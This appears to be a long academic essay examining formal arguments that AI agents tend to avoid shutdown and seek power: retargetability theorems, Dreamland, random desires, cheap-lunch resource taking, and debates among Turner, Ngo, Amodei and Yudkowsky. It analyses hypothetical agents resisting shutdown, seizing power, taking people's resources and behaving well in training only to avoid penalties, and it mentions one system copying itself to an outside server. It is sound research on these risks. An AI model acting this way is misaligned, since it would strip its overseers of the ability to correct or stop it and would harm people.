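| Choose the worst end state | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Choose at random among those worth at least 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
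| Choose with probability proportional to e^utility | 36% | 76% | 91% | 97% | 75% |
| Draw two at random (possibly the same one twice) and take the better | 56% | 69% | 81% | 94% | 75% |
| Draw one end state at random | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always accept shutdown | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages match because every rule in the table, apart from the one that always accepts shutdown, distinguishes the four end states only by their utilities. Over all 24 orderings, each end state takes each rank equally often, so the agent ends up in each a quarter of the time.

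The agent that picks the worst end state is the least surprising of these. Minimizing a utility function is the same as maximizing its negative, so this agent is still a perfect optimizer. The satisficer is a better test because it often passes over the best option, yet it avoids shutdown just as often on average.

So the 3/4 figure doesn't depend on perfect optimization. It depends on the option structure, meaning which outcomes remain reachable after each available action, and on the decision rule having no built-in preference for shutdown that survives a change of parameter. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that accepts shutdown under every parameter setting, because no permutation can change its choice.

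### A condition that goalless systems meet

The agent that draws an end state at random has no goal, yet it avoids shutdown as often as the perfect optimizer does. It also meets Turner and Tadepalli's condition trivially, because the condition restricts only settings that make shutdown more likely than the alternatives, and this agent has no such settings.

In an even simpler example of theirs, Pac-Man's behaviour depends on a number from 1 to 6. He walks into the ghost if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number saves him, so even this very simple rule is retargetable.

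In the ordinary sense, an agent is retargetable if changing its goal parameter changes which outcomes it brings about. The formal condition is looser, because the random drawer satisfies it even though its behaviour doesn't depend on any parameter. A proof that formally retargetable systems tend to avoid shutdown therefore doesn't show that goal-directed systems do so because they are goal-directed.

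The result also depends on what the parameter is about. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, supposing that the agent has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the agent is rewarded for the move itself, climbing down is best under only one in five orderings of the moves, so the agent dies under the rest. If it is rewarded for what it finally reaches, the same mathematics predicts that it will tend to survive, because there are far more places to end up alive than dead. In this respect, planning over represented outcomes is closer to what the coffee argument needs than "selects whatever scores highest" is.

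### What pursuing a goal adds

Every rule except the last has the same average, so goal-directed optimization can't explain that average. Its effect appears in the other columns of the table. If we raise the reward for shutdown until it is higher than the rest, the optimizer goes from certainly avoiding shutdown to certainly accepting it, while the random drawer's behavior doesn't change. By Woodward's test, the ranking of shutdown therefore makes a difference to what the optimizer does but not to what the random drawer does. Explaining why a particular optimizer avoided shutdown requires knowing its goal, whereas the only explanation for a random drawer is that three of the four end states were not shutdown.

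Goals also persist from one choice to the next. Suppose engineers unexpectedly return the agents to the junction after each choice, until every agent still running has chosen ten times. An optimizer with a fixed goal makes the same choice every time, so if the rewards are exchangeable, 75% of a large group of optimizers will still be running at the end. The random drawers choose afresh each time, so only about 6% of them (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056) will still be running. A single trial couldn't have distinguished the two groups. The difference matters in practice because pressing the button again may shut down a machine that stayed on by luck.

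The junction is also too easy, because any agent can open a door. Suppose the hallway instead has ten junctions in a row, each with two doors, one of which leads to shutdown. An agent that opens doors at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting past all ten. An agent that first picks one of the four end states at random and then plans a route to it still avoids shutdown 75% of the time.

Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination. The agent that draws at random in their long-range examples is like the driver. It has no reason to prefer the destination it drew, but it still has to plan a route and follow it. In a long environment, then, the agent with "no goal at all" needs a good deal of goal-directed behaviour to match the optimizer.

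Ability matters for the same reason. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early deep-learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, and no choice of rewards would have made it do so. In that sense, engineers couldn't retarget it. A stronger algorithm, Go-Explore, can explore the level and remember how to return to promising places, so changing the rewards changes where it ends up. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to retarget, because an agent that can do many tasks must be able to reach many outcomes.

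They thought the reinforcement-learning agents of 2022 were unlikely to resist shutdown because those agents couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions required. If that is the reason, the safety would last only until agents could learn them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) prove in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that, under simplifying assumptions, an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

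An agent that pursues a goal can also find another way when somebody blocks the first one. *The ground of optimization* includes this robustness in its definition of an optimizing system, in which some part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target states, from many starting points and despite disturbances along the way. A ball in a valley fits this definition, since it rolls back to the bottom after a push. But it has no adjustable target, so nobody could send it up the hill by changing one number inside it. An agent in the library example has an adjustable target and can also cope with disturbances. If we reverse its ranking, it will head for a different room, and if we lock the hallway door, it will use a side passage, provided it knows of one.

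Sealing off the rooms themselves reduces the share of orderings under which an optimizer avoids shutdown. If engineers brick up the garden, the optimizer can choose only the library, the workshop or shutdown, and it avoids shutdown under two thirds of the possible orderings of those three options. If they brick up all three rooms, it shuts down regardless of its goal.

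## What the set of possible goals and the environment contribute

If every agent is a perfect optimizer that cares about the distant future, any difference in how often such agents avoid shutdown must come from their environment or their goals. For example, bricking up rooms makes an optimizer avoid shutdown less often, even though it chooses in exactly the same way as before.

### Dreamland

Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that each stand for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms in Thorstad's example. The theorem of Turner and colleagues then implies that Dreamland is a better choice than either room for most reward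 functions.

Suppose we replace shutdown with Dreamland, a set of 97 harmless end states, in the building with the library, the garden and the workshop. The agent now has 100 possible end states, and if the rewards are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the best. An optimizer therefore avoids Dreamland under only 3 in 100 orderings, whereas it avoided the single shutdown state under 75 in 100.

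Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If they accept the count, the danger is easy to remove, because developers could tell their agents about Dreamland and most would enter it. If they reply that an intelligent agent would recognize the sheep-counting states as much alike and value them similarly, they no longer rely on the number of states, so they can't infer much from the usual model having only one state for shutdown. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, and it is surely the better one.

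The reply also changes the share of orderings under which the agent avoids Dreamland. If the agent gives all 97 Dreamland states the same reward, they count as one option and the share is 3/4 again. If it also values the library, the garden and the workshop equally, it has one option on each side and the share falls to 1/2. So the share depends on how many outcomes the agent would value differently, which a map of the building doesn't show.

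Modellers differ on how many states they use to represent shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a set of safe states that an agent cannot leave once it enters.

A robot that wants coffee wouldn't enter Dreamland, no matter how large it was, because there is no coffee there. Dreamland attracts agents only if their goals could be about anything, including sheep.

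### Goals that favour shutdown

Now keep the original four end states and change the goals. Suppose a share q of agents rank shutdown first, and the others have exchangeable rewards. Agents in the first group always shut down, and the others avoid shutdown three quarters of the time, so the overall share that avoids it is

(1 − q) × 3/4

At q = 0.9, this share is 7.5%. With m ordinary end states and k harmless ones, the share becomes (1 − q) × m/(m + k), where q is now the share of agents whose favourite state is certain to be a harmless one. The table gives some values.

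| End states | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ordinary, 1 shutdown | 75% | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| 99 ordinary, 1 shutdown | 99% | 49.5% | 9.9% |
| 3 ordinary, 97 harmless | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

All the agents in the table optimize perfectly. Adding ordinary end states can't push the share that avoids shutdown above 1 − q, so having many options matters little if most agents already want to shut down. Goals can also raise that share. If 90% of agents rank shutdown last and the rest have exchangeable rewards, 97.5% avoid it.

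The 7.5% figure is less reassuring when many AIs share a goal. If a developer trains one model and runs a million copies, the copies presumably do. There would then be a 7.5% chance that all of them avoid shutdown, which is worse than a guarantee that 75,000 of them will.

In another result, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, the agent's goal also determines what it does. Thorstad describes an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to stop anyone from pressing it. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to get after the button is pressed. One of his assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, so the proof doesn't cover an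 agent that minds the interference itself.

### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

Thorstad's deeper objection is to counting permutations. In his example, an agent values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2, so it shuts down. If we swap the 3 with the value of a state in the right-hand room, it goes right instead. But we learn little about the agent from this swap, because it acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Turner and Tadepalli say explicitly that they mean a tendency across parameter settings. To forecast behavior from that tendency, we need to know which settings could easily have come about.

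Thorstad illustrates the gap with his own values. He could help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four actions, and in 18 of them a crime gets the highest value. This is the same 3/4 as in the library example, but nobody would conclude that Thorstad had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the fraction without making him more dangerous.

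Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises a related objection to what he calls designer neutrality. We want to know what is likely to happen given the choices human designers will make. If we assume nothing about the designers, we learn at most that they should use some judgement.

Krakovna and Kramar give the best reply. They accept that training shapes an agent's goals and permute only the rewards that training leaves open. In their example, the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that wanted the coin would have behaved the same as one that wanted to reach the end. When the coin was somewhere else, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

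Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They then consider a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it visited in training. The rewards of the new states had no effect on its training behaviour, so rearranging them gives another reward function in the set.

Suppose the agent can shut down or go to any of n places that it can keep revisiting. For any compatible goal that favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these places makes the agent avoid shutdown if it gives enough weight to the future, because it can then collect the larger reward repeatedly instead of only once. The theorem of Turner and Tadepalli then implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 5/6 if there are five such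 places.

This is an improvement because it no longer treats a trained agent as if it could have ended up with any goal. But it assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the goals compatible with its training, so what it learned has no bearing on how it values unfamiliar things. People aren't like this. Thorstad may never have had a chance to blackmail anyone as a child, but learning not to rob people presumably also taught him something about blackmail.

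Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent never experienced shutdown in training. If it had, the reward for shutdown could no longer be swapped freely with other rewards. They describe the random choice of goal and the complete break with training as simplifications that they hope others will relax.

### Randomly drawn desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that the desires of his superintelligent agent, Sia, are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks how much instrumental convergence would follow.

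He represents Sia's desires as a function that gives each possible world a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies her. His random draw has these features:

- We expect every world to satisfy her equally well.
- A world is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- Learning how much she likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes another.

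Gallow proves that, for any two actions with different expected consequences, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. If she has only two options, we can't predict her choice better than a coin toss would. This is compatible with the library example, where Sia is as likely to prefer shutdown to the library as the reverse, but has only a one-in-four chance of preferring shutdown to all three rooms. With three or more options, Gallow finds that randomly drawn desires make some choices more likely than others.

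Sia values a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes. Averages tend to be less extreme than single values, so a gamble is less likely than a sure thing to be her best option (or her worst). Suppose she can choose a certain outcome or either of two coin tosses, each between two other outcomes. If her desires follow a normal distribution, she picks the certain outcome about 36.6% of the time and each coin toss about 31.7% of the time. This is a fairly small bias toward leaving less to chance.

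Sia will later choose between prizes a and b, and she can first change her desires so that she will certainly choose a. Even if she cares whether her desires change, she is comparing one world, where she changes them and gets a, with the better of two worlds, where she keeps them and gets a or b. If she is equally likely to rank these three worlds in any order, she keeps her desires two times out of three. This assumes that she judges the change by her present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its desires.

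**Having more choices later.** Each day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes, there is a one-in-ten chance that she likes the first one best, so she passes it up 90% of the time. Gallow finds a bias towards waiting both when Sia commits to a whole plan in advance and when she decides each day, anticipating her later choices.

Bostrom's list also included survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources, and Gallow finds no general bias towards any of these. Sia may even leave more to chance by enhancing her own mind, because she doesn't know what she would choose afterwards. If she is a very disruptive agent, ending her life may leave less to chance than protecting it.

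Russian roulette shows why wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option and many start with playing, so if Sia is equally likely to choose any plan, she will probably play.

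The example depends on an odd feature of the game, though, because the safe option gives Sia a life with no further decisions. A real machine that keeps running usually has more choices than one that doesn't, so its circumstances would make the bias towards having choices favour survival. The bias towards leaving less to chance is more general. Gallow proves that, if Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, this bias holds in every decision where she can care about which option she took as well as what came of it, and he thinks real decisions are like this. He is more cautious about the bias towards keeping her desires. He knows of no natural way to spread probabilities over the decisions Sia might face, so he claims only that, in a great many decisions, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.

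Whether Sia will seek resources also depends on her circumstances. Even if each of her plans is equally likely to appeal to her, she will probably start by earning money if nearly all the plans open to her start that way. In other cases, gathering resources would hinder her. Gallow imagines a Sia who wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and gathering resources first would delay the milk.

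The biases can also conflict. In a reply to a critic, Gallow considered an early action that opens up more plans but makes their results less predictable. Sia's bias towards having choices makes her more likely to take the action, while her bias against leaving things to chance makes her less likely to. He said he had no idea which effect would be stronger. A bias towards an action also doesn't make that action likely. He noted that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

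Gallow's weakest assumption is that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much she likes any other. She would usually like two worlds about equally if they differed by only a grain of sand. Gallow asks anyone who objects to his random draw to say which distribution he should use instead. Arbital's online reference entry *Instrumental convergence* suggests one answer. It counts a strategy as convergent if the strategy suits most goals that have a compact description.

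"Make as many paperclips as possible" has a short description, but a goal that gives each of 100 end states its own arbitrary reward requires a list of 100 numbers. Most short goals would treat the sheep-counting states of Dreamland alike, so the size of Dreamland would stop mattering. But what counts as short depends on the language used to describe the goal, and we would also have to assume that the goals of real AI systems are short in a language we would recognize.

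### Ranking options by power

Tarsney's framework needs weaker assumptions about goals than Gallow's. Tarsney assumes that every permutation of an agent's utilities is equally likely, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The agent moves through a decision tree made of choices and chance events. At each position, it has a set of available lotteries, which are the probability distributions over final outcomes that it could bring about from there. Roughly, an agent with a larger set has more power.

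If position A offers every lottery that position B offers and some others too, a random agent is more likely to choose A than B. If an agent at A could also take any lottery available at B and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, then every agent that isn't completely indifferent will prefer A. It will even accept a small risk of something bad to get there.

Tarsney uses these comparisons to support several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could usually have obtained that lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Free information can't shrink an agent's set of lotteries because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power might extend the set in every direction, but Tarsney admits this involves quite a bit of idealization.

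Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, while Tarsney finds some support for it, mainly because Tarsney lets a living agent bring about the same outcome that would follow if it were dead. Gallow treats these outcomes as different worlds, because Sia might care how she got there.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. Suppose an agent in the four-room building (counting shutdown as a room) can have one of two devices. The first lets it rule out one room, then sends it to one of the other three at random. The second lets it pick a room and sends it there half the time, and otherwise to one of the other three at random. Which device gives it more power?

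Tarsney's proof uses devices like these. An agent that is easy to please, because it likes most rooms, mainly wants to avoid the worst one, while an agent that is hard to please mainly wants a better chance at the best one. The table gives the expected utility of each device for one agent of each kind. It also includes a machine that takes the agent to its chosen room 97% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time.

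| What the agent can do | Easy to please (rooms worth 10, 9, 8, 0) | Hard to please (rooms worth 10, 2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one room | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Favour one room | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Choose a room with 97% reliability | 9.9 | 9.7 |

Shuffling the values among the rooms doesn't change the first two rows. Even if all permutations are equally likely, we can't tell which device an agent will choose without knowing whether it is easy or hard to please. Tarsney proves that a ranking of positions by power can't predict the choices of random agents in general unless it leaves some positions unranked.

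The problem largely disappears when an agent can get near-absolute power, as the last row shows. Both agents want the machine because it gives each of them nearly the best outcome by its own goals. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more informative about agents that have a good chance of complete control.

The agents' goals still affect how much they will risk to gain complete control. Suppose a bid for complete control gives an agent a utility of 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The hard-to-please agent can get 5.5 without the bid, so it will try if its chance of success is above 55%. The easy-to-please agent can get 9 without the bid, so it needs a chance above 90%.

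An agent can have absolute power in Tarsney's sense without depriving anyone else of it. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents who want different things and won't defer to one another are more likely to lose power when others gain it, but Tarsney leaves open when this happens.

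### What it costs to take resources

Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) had already tried to prove a similar claim in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. An action can use up resources, produce new ones or change the state of its region. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions' final states, and it chooses the strategy that maximizes this total.

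Their key concept is a "cheap lunch", a strategy in one region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point produces extra. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually repay the energy that went into them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the following about an agent that has a cheap lunch available in some region, provided its plans elsewhere leave enough resources free to start it:

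1. If the agent doesn't care what happens in the region, at least one of its best strategies takes resources from there.
2. If those resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them, all its best strategies take resources from the region.
3. The second result holds even if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

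They illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it may value the 1s in some regions more than those in others.

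Suppose people live in a region with four 1s, and the only other region has four 0s. Each 1 in the other region is worth 1 point to the agent. If the agent left the people alone, it would have to burn two of the 0s there to turn the remaining two into 1s, for 2 points. If it burns all four of the people's bits, it can turn all four 0s into 1s, for 4 points. An agent that doesn't care about the people's region will therefore burn everything in it.

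Now suppose the agent values each of the people's 1s at w. It would lose 4w and gain 2 points by burning them all, so it burns them if w is below 0.5 and leaves them alone if w is above 0.5. The agent optimizes perfectly in both cases. Thorstad points out that somebody has to set these weights and that human designers would naturally give the human region a high one, so the agent would move resources into that region. He finds the results for indifferent agents unsurprising and compares them to his own grinding of coffee beans, whose welfare he cares little about.

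Benson-Tilsen and Soares would reply that a high weight isn't enough. The agent wants more 1s, and human preferences are far more complicated, so an agent that cared about the region might still rearrange it in ways people would hate. This is a fair point about the real world, where no single number stands for caring about people. But as Thorstad says, the theorems do nothing to show that an AI's preferences would be so unlike ours.

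The theorems also depend on how the model treats the cost of taking resources:

- A cheap lunch leaves no permanent cost by definition. If people resisted, and overcoming them used up five units of energy for good, an agent that burned their four bits would lose a unit overall. It would leave them alone even if w were zero.
- Only the final state counts, so delays are free. Gallow's milk-fetching Sia would lose something by stopping to gather resources, but this agent doesn't.
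- Extra resources never do the agent any harm, and it can act on each region separately.
- The agent can work out its best strategy exactly, however complicated the universe is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this comes close to assuming omniscience.

They defend the assumption of low cost by pointing out how much energy is available on Earth. An average square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds around a hundred million joules in plants and other living matter. Richer resources elsewhere in the solar system wouldn't protect us, because an agent could take those and ours too. They accept that an agent will trade with people as long as it gains more from trade than from force, but expect this to change if the agent becomes much more powerful than humanity.

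These costs are all physical. Gallow adds that a cost is something an agent doesn't want to bear, so we can't call the costs low without assuming something about its desires. If an agent hates violence or wasting time, it has costs that energy use doesn't measure. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can include a dislike of the damage in the agent's utility for the region, but a dislike of violence itself is harder to include, because their utility function depends only on how the regions end up.

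### Applying the kairetic test

For each claim about power, we can now remove or weaken the assumptions about goals and the environment and see whether the claim still follows.

The claim that power would help realize many goals needs almost no assumption about how goals are distributed. If a more powerful position extends the set of lotteries available to an agent in every direction, that position is better for every goal except complete indifference. We can therefore drop the assumptions about permutations, normal distributions and independence, but we still have to assume an environment in which the agent gains the new lotteries without giving up the old ones.

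The claim that most optimizers will avoid shutdown depends on both the set of possible goals and the environment. In the four-room building, we can loosen the assumption that all rewards are exchangeable and let some agents rank shutdown first, but the claim holds only if they make up less than a third of the total. At one third, exactly half of all agents avoid shutdown. The Dreamland example shows that the claim also depends on the environment's option structure.

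If we keep loosening the assumptions, the only remaining premise is that, for more than half of the agents, some reachable alternative serves their goal better than shutdown. This is very close to the conclusion. Goal-directed optimization provides the remaining step, from what the agents prefer to what they do. The counting arguments are useful only if they give us a reason to believe the premise.

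To explain why one particular optimizer avoided shutdown, we need only a loose description of its own goal, not the distribution of possible goals, as with the system that copied itself to an outside server. We can describe the environment just as loosely, saying only that the agent could avoid shutdown and still reach its goal. The explanation doesn't depend, for example, on whether the building had three other rooms or ninety-nine.

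For the claim that agents will take resources from people, we can discard the bits, the regions and the exact amounts of energy. What survives is a comparison:

gain elsewhere > loss the agent sees in the human region + cost of taking the resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares set the last term to zero when they define a cheap lunch. Their conclusion no longer follows if we leave that term open, so the assumption that an agent gives up little by taking resources is a difference-maker rather than a harmless idealization.

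The same comparison applies to pursuing power to a catastrophic degree. If near-absolute power is within reach, we can loosen the assumptions about goals somewhat, because an agent that can have nearly anything will want control whether it is easy or hard to please. But we still need to assume that it would be dissatisfied with the alternative and that it sees little loss in what happens to people, and neither assumption follows from the fact that it optimizes.

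## Whether training and mixed motives make a difference

An argument about power-seeking can safely leave out training only if training makes no difference to whether a system optimizes, what it wants, or what it refuses to do. Several public disputes among AI researchers are about whether this condition holds, although the participants mostly didn't put it that way.

### Spherical cows

AI researchers Alexander Turner and Richard Ngo argued online about whether theorems on optimal policies are useful for understanding real agents. Ngo thought that studying optimal policies at all was misguided. He suggested that the optimal policy for a human would be whatever arrangement of neurons is best for reproduction, and that a person with that arrangement would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. Knowing this doesn't help anyone predict or change how people behave.

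Turner replied that engineers often train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually, so anyone whose safety plan would fail once the policy is optimal needs a good reason to think it will work earlier. He compared the dispute to one person explaining how spherical cows roll downhill and another objecting that real cows aren't spheres. He thought it better to start with the sphere and then work out which differences from real cows are worth modelling.

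This is a defence of Galilean idealization, because Turner expected to put the missing detail back. He described the optimal case as a relaxed version of the problem and a first step. A minimalist would have to make the stronger claim that the cow's shape makes no difference to what we want to explain.

Ngo accepted that simplified models can be useful but thought this one described a different phenomenon. He compared it to making a cow spherical by giving it infinite weight, which would produce a black hole. The proofs Turner mentioned cover algorithms that keep a separate entry for every state. A task described by 50 yes-or-no facts has about 10¹⁵ states, and an agent that visited a million of them per second would take 36 years to see each one once. A neural network has to generalize from the tiny fraction it has seen. Ngo called the optimal policy a cheat sheet, which resembles skill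 only in very simple cases, and thought it as poor a guide to real agents as Blockhead is to intelligence.

He also denied that we have to understand the optimum first. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the computer game StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, wasn't going to take over the world.

Turner's best reply didn't assume optimality. He couldn't say how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he could say that Kasparov wouldn't let him force checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if we can see that most goals are better served by avoiding shutdown, a much cleverer system can see it too. He contrasted this with a bad argument, which predicts that an agent will become a god because some convoluted series of actions would make it one. An optimal agent would carry out those actions, but a merely brilliant one might never find them. That prediction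 depends on optimality, whereas the prediction about shutdown only requires a system clever enough to notice what we have noticed.

Ngo's other objection is about goals. A system would resist shutdown after training, for the sake of whatever goals it had learned, and these may be quite unlike the rewards that engineers used. Ngo imagined that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, might easily produce rule-followers but produce a working planner only with great difficulty. Agents trained on almost any reward function could then perform well without acquiring any convergent instrumental goals. The theorems would still be true, since most reward functions would still have an optimal policy that avoids shutdown, but hardly any trained agent would follow such a policy.

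Turner later conceded the point about optimal policies. He wrote that not listening to Ngo had been "a serious error" and had made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems had interesting implications for an agent that plans by applying an internal utility function to the outcomes it represents. This version is narrower and much easier to defend as a minimalist model. It includes a goal and planning, but leaves open whether training produces systems with either.

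Turner and Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption of optimality in 2022. Krakovna and Kramar partly answered the objection about goals by permuting only the rewards that training had left open, but they assumed that the agent had learned a goal and would act on it. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, they replaced one idealization, optimality, with another, compatibility with training. This seems right, because an agent that has learned a bundle of rules has no goal to permute.

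Ngo does take the danger seriously. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which he co-wrote, argues that many goals give a system reasons to seek power, that training would reinforce such goals, and that misaligned AIs could gain control of key levers of power. Only the claim about reinforcement is missing from the coffee robot's story. Suppose a system has picked up a misaligned goal of broad scope and expects its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. It behaves well to avoid the penalties and earns a high reward, which strengthens the goal that made it behave. Once it notices that training is over, it has less reason to hold back.

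Training is a difference-maker in this argument, but we can leave out the data, the architecture and the length of the training run. We do have to keep the premise that supervisors rewarded good behaviour whatever the motive behind it. If they could see motives and penalized the bad ones, the conclusion would no longer follow.

### One goal or many

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised a different objection in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He attributed to pessimists the argument that an AI trained on many kinds of task learns that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and then applies that lesson to the real world. He thought they mistook a vague argument about incentives for a proof. One of the argument's hidden assumptions, he wrote, is that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it by whatever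 means will achieve it.

He said that his company's researchers had found something much more complicated. Language models first learn to predict a vast amount of human writing, and they inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from it. Later training seems to select among these motives more than it gives the model a new goal. It can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out the method from the goal alone.

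That last point weakens Omohundro's argument the most. A model trained to write code may just do that, without evaluating whether seizing a data centre would raise its chances of finishing. In an online discussion of the essay, one of Amodei's defenders compared such a model to a person who agrees that an argument for taking over the world is sound, but isn't moved by it and does something else.

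Amodei was still worried because he expected some of the strange behaviour of AI models to be coherent and persistent, and some of that to be destructive. A model might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game and has to beat everyone else. It might also just have a power-hungry personality, in which case it would seek power without treating power as a means to anything, and the coffee robot's reasoning wouldn't explain its behaviour.

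Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already rejected the charge that pessimists assume an AI with a single goal, and the institute quoted his answer against Amodei, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Yudkowsky said that people talk about a superintelligence that only wants paperclips because the calculation is simpler, and that they would get the same results if it wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred things that level off at different rates. In Strevens's terms, "it only wants paperclips" is a false statement that flags the number of goals as irrelevant. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an AI with a huge mix of complicated preferences, so Amodei was wrong to suggest that pessimists in general assume a single goal.

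It doesn't follow that the number of goals really is irrelevant. Let r be the amount of resources an agent controls, and suppose that its goal is worth r/(r + 1) to it. The first few units are worth a lot, but the total can never reach 1. The agent has 9 units now and could have 999 by seizing power, so it would gain

999/1000 − 9/10 = 0.099

If the agent also attaches a penalty of 0.2 to disempowering people, it will leave them alone. But if the goal is worth r, with no levelling off, seizing power gains the agent 990, which far outweighs the penalty. Both agents have one goal and the same penalty, and they differ only in whether the goal's value levels off.

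If the agent has n goals that level off in the same way, each with weight 1/n, satisfying all of them completely is still worth 1. The agent does best by dividing its resources equally, for a total value of r/(r + n). With two goals, it would gain 0.180 from seizing power, and the penalty still deters it. With three, it would gain 0.247, and the penalty no longer deters it.

| What the agent values, apart from the penalty of 0.2 | Gain from seizing power | Does it seize power? |
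|---|---|---|
| One goal that levels off | 0.099 | No |
| Two such goals | 0.180 | No |
| Three such goals | 0.247 | Yes |
| A hundred such goals | 0.826 | Yes |
| One such goal, plus 0.001 for every unit of resources | 1.089 | Yes |
| One goal worth 1 for every unit of resources | 990 | Yes |

So the number of goals can matter, but here the agent with more goals is more dangerous, because each goal needs its own resources. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the three goals together are equivalent to a single goal worth r/(r + 3). Once we know how quickly the agent's total value levels off, counting its goals adds nothing. But we do have to know that, and we can't work it out just from knowing that the agent only wants paperclips.

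If none of the goals level off, an agent with many goals may behave as if it had one. For example, if a staple is worth twice as much to the agent as a paperclip and takes the same resources to make, the agent will make only staples.

The fifth row of the table corresponds to an argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that a big mix of preferences will probably include at least one open-ended preference, which makes the whole mix open-ended. The numbers partly support this argument. An open-ended preference worth just over 0.0001 per unit is enough to overcome the penalty. If seizing power brought in a million units, a preference worth about a thousandth as much per unit would be enough.

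The table also assumes that seizing power always works. If failure would leave the agent with nothing, the agent in the first row needs a chance of success above 90% even without the penalty, while the one in the last row needs only about 0.9%. Carlsmith makes this objection to the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He argues that one open-ended preference gives an AI some reason to take over the world, but it doesn't follow that the AI will try, unless taking over has almost no downside. He adds that the AI might not have many different motives, and might end up caring only about something closely related to its training reward.

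### The right kind of goal

Yudkowsky thinks the argument only has to assume that none of the AI's goals is a future full of happy beings who care about one another. His model therefore still depends on what the AI's goals are. He argues that an AI with a hundred goals is, for practical purposes, no more likely to want such a future than an AI with one goal, just as a hundred monkeys are no more likely than one to type out Shakespeare. Training on human text might make that goal vastly more likely and still leave it very improbable.

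The strength of this argument depends on how likely each goal is to be the right one. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, a hundred independent goals have about a one-in-10,000 chance of including the right one. If each has a one-in-a-hundred chance, they have about a 63% chance. Amodei's claim about inherited motives implies that the chance for each goal is far higher than one in a million, and a model that learned its motives from people presumably didn't draw them independently from all possible motives.

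Having the right motive among others isn't enough, though. The penalty of 0.2 is a motive of the right kind, but the others outweigh it in most rows of the table.

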